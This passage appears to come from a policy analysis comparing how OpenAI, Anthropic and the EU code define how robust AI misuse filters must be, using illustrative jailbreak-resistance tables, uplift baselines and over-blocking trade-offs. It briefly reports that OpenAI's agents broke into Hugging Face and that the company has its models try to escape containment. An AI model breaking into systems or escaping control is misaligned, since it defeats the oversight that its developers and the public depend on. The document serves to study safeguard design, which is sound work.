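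OpenAI may still be complying with the code despite these omissions, because the code lets companies remove details from public summaries if publishing them would weaken a safeguard. The Commission receives the full framework, but readers of the summary can't learn how hard OpenAI's filters must be to break.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company will confirm internally, and show outsiders, that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the updated version as having stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a severe risk. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the safeguards against misuse of biology apply only when OpenAI deploys a model outside the company. By contrast, Anthropic's recommendations for the highest threshold cover threats from malicious employees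 with full access, and even from the chief executive.

OpenAI's tiers describe who would gain from a model, not who will attack its safeguards. A novice may gain the most from a model's help with a known poison, but may get that help using a jailbreak that an expert published for fun. If OpenAI tested a filter only against novices because its tier mentions them, the test would leave out the experts who write such jailbreaks.

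OpenAI has been changing its rules quickly. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

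Much of that November post is about a different attacker, the model itself. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company has had teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its isolated systems. The EU code already included AI models in its definition of insider threats. Containing a model doesn't block any user's questions, so a company can assume a very strong attacker without causing over-refusal, although containment still costs money and slows research.

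### Help compared with what?

These documents also differ on the baseline for uplift. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's second threshold measures it against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The EU code has no baseline for filters. However, it exempts a model from the duty to prevent theft if a more capable model is already free to download, so the baseline for theft is whatever is available today.

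Suppose 1% of novices who attempt some harm would succeed with the tools of 2021, 3% with today's free models, and 3.1% with a new commercial model that has no filter. The new model roughly triples the 2021 success rate, so it seems to need a strict filter. But it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the success rate with today's free models, so a filter that blocks many chemists would prevent very few successful attempts.

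A fixed baseline therefore encourages over-blocking as free models improve, while a moving baseline, like that of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, can hide the rise from 1% to 3%. A single company's filter can't reverse that rise, so a developer could avoid both errors by using today's baseline to decide how strict its filter should be and reporting the rise since 2021 separately.

### Three ways to write the duty

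A rule can name the attacker a safeguard must stop, as the EU code does for theft. It can set a minimum test, as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard does. Or it can require a reasoned case for each model, as Anthropic's policy does. A developer can comply with any of these and still get the safeguard wrong. Three hypothetical filters for chemistry questions illustrate this.

| Filter (illustrative) | Time a novice needs to break it | Time an expert needs | Known jailbreaks that work | Toxicologists' harmless requests blocked |
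|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly on known jailbreaks | 200 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 5% |
| Blocks nearly all chemistry | 300 hours | 60 hours | 0 | 90% |
| More accurate classifier | 200 hours | 50 hours | 0 | 10% |

If the rule requires that a novice need at least 100 hours to break a filter, all three filters comply. An expert would break the first within an afternoon and might share the jailbreak. The second passes by the widest margin but is nearly useless to toxicologists. Changing the rule to require that an expert need at least 40 hours would exclude the first filter but not the second.

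All three filters would also pass a minimum test that requires blocking every known jailbreak. The test is easy to apply and hard to dispute, so it is useful against a company that has done almost nothing. But once the test is public, a developer can train its filter on exactly those jailbreaks, as with the first filter. The EU code calls for state-of-the-art testing methods to try to keep its requirements current, but this makes it less clear what a company has to do.

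To fix the problem, a limit on wrongful blocks would have to apply separately to the professions that the filter affects most. If a service received 10 million harmless requests a day and the limit were 0.1% of the total, the second filter could block 9,000 of 10,000 requests from toxicologists and still comply, provided it rarely blocked anyone else.

A reasoned case can take all of this into account, including how quickly the developer repairs a broken filter and what attackers could get elsewhere, but the developer chooses the assumptions. Suppose a company argues that 1,000 people a year will attempt a catastrophe, that 2% of them will defeat the filter and that 0.1% of those will succeed. This implies one catastrophe every 50 years. If 5,000 people a year attempt it, the same percentages imply one every ten years, and nobody outside the company can easily check which estimate of attempts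 is more accurate.

A reasoned case can also lead to over-blocking, because the broadest filter is usually the easiest to defend to a reader who asks only about risk.

The EU code doesn't say how robust a filter must be, but it requires each signatory to send the Commission a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and how its safeguards meet the robustness duty. Most usefully, the report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold, so that evidence can contradict it. The company in the example could write that its explanation fails if more than 2,000 people a year attempt a catastrophe, or if an expert finds a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours. If either happened, the company would have to revise the report.

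A company could add a similar condition for the opposite error, such as treating its filter as too broad if it blocks more than 20% of toxicologists' harmless requests. The code doesn't require one, and a company that volunteered it would give regulators and customers a new way to find fault with its filter.
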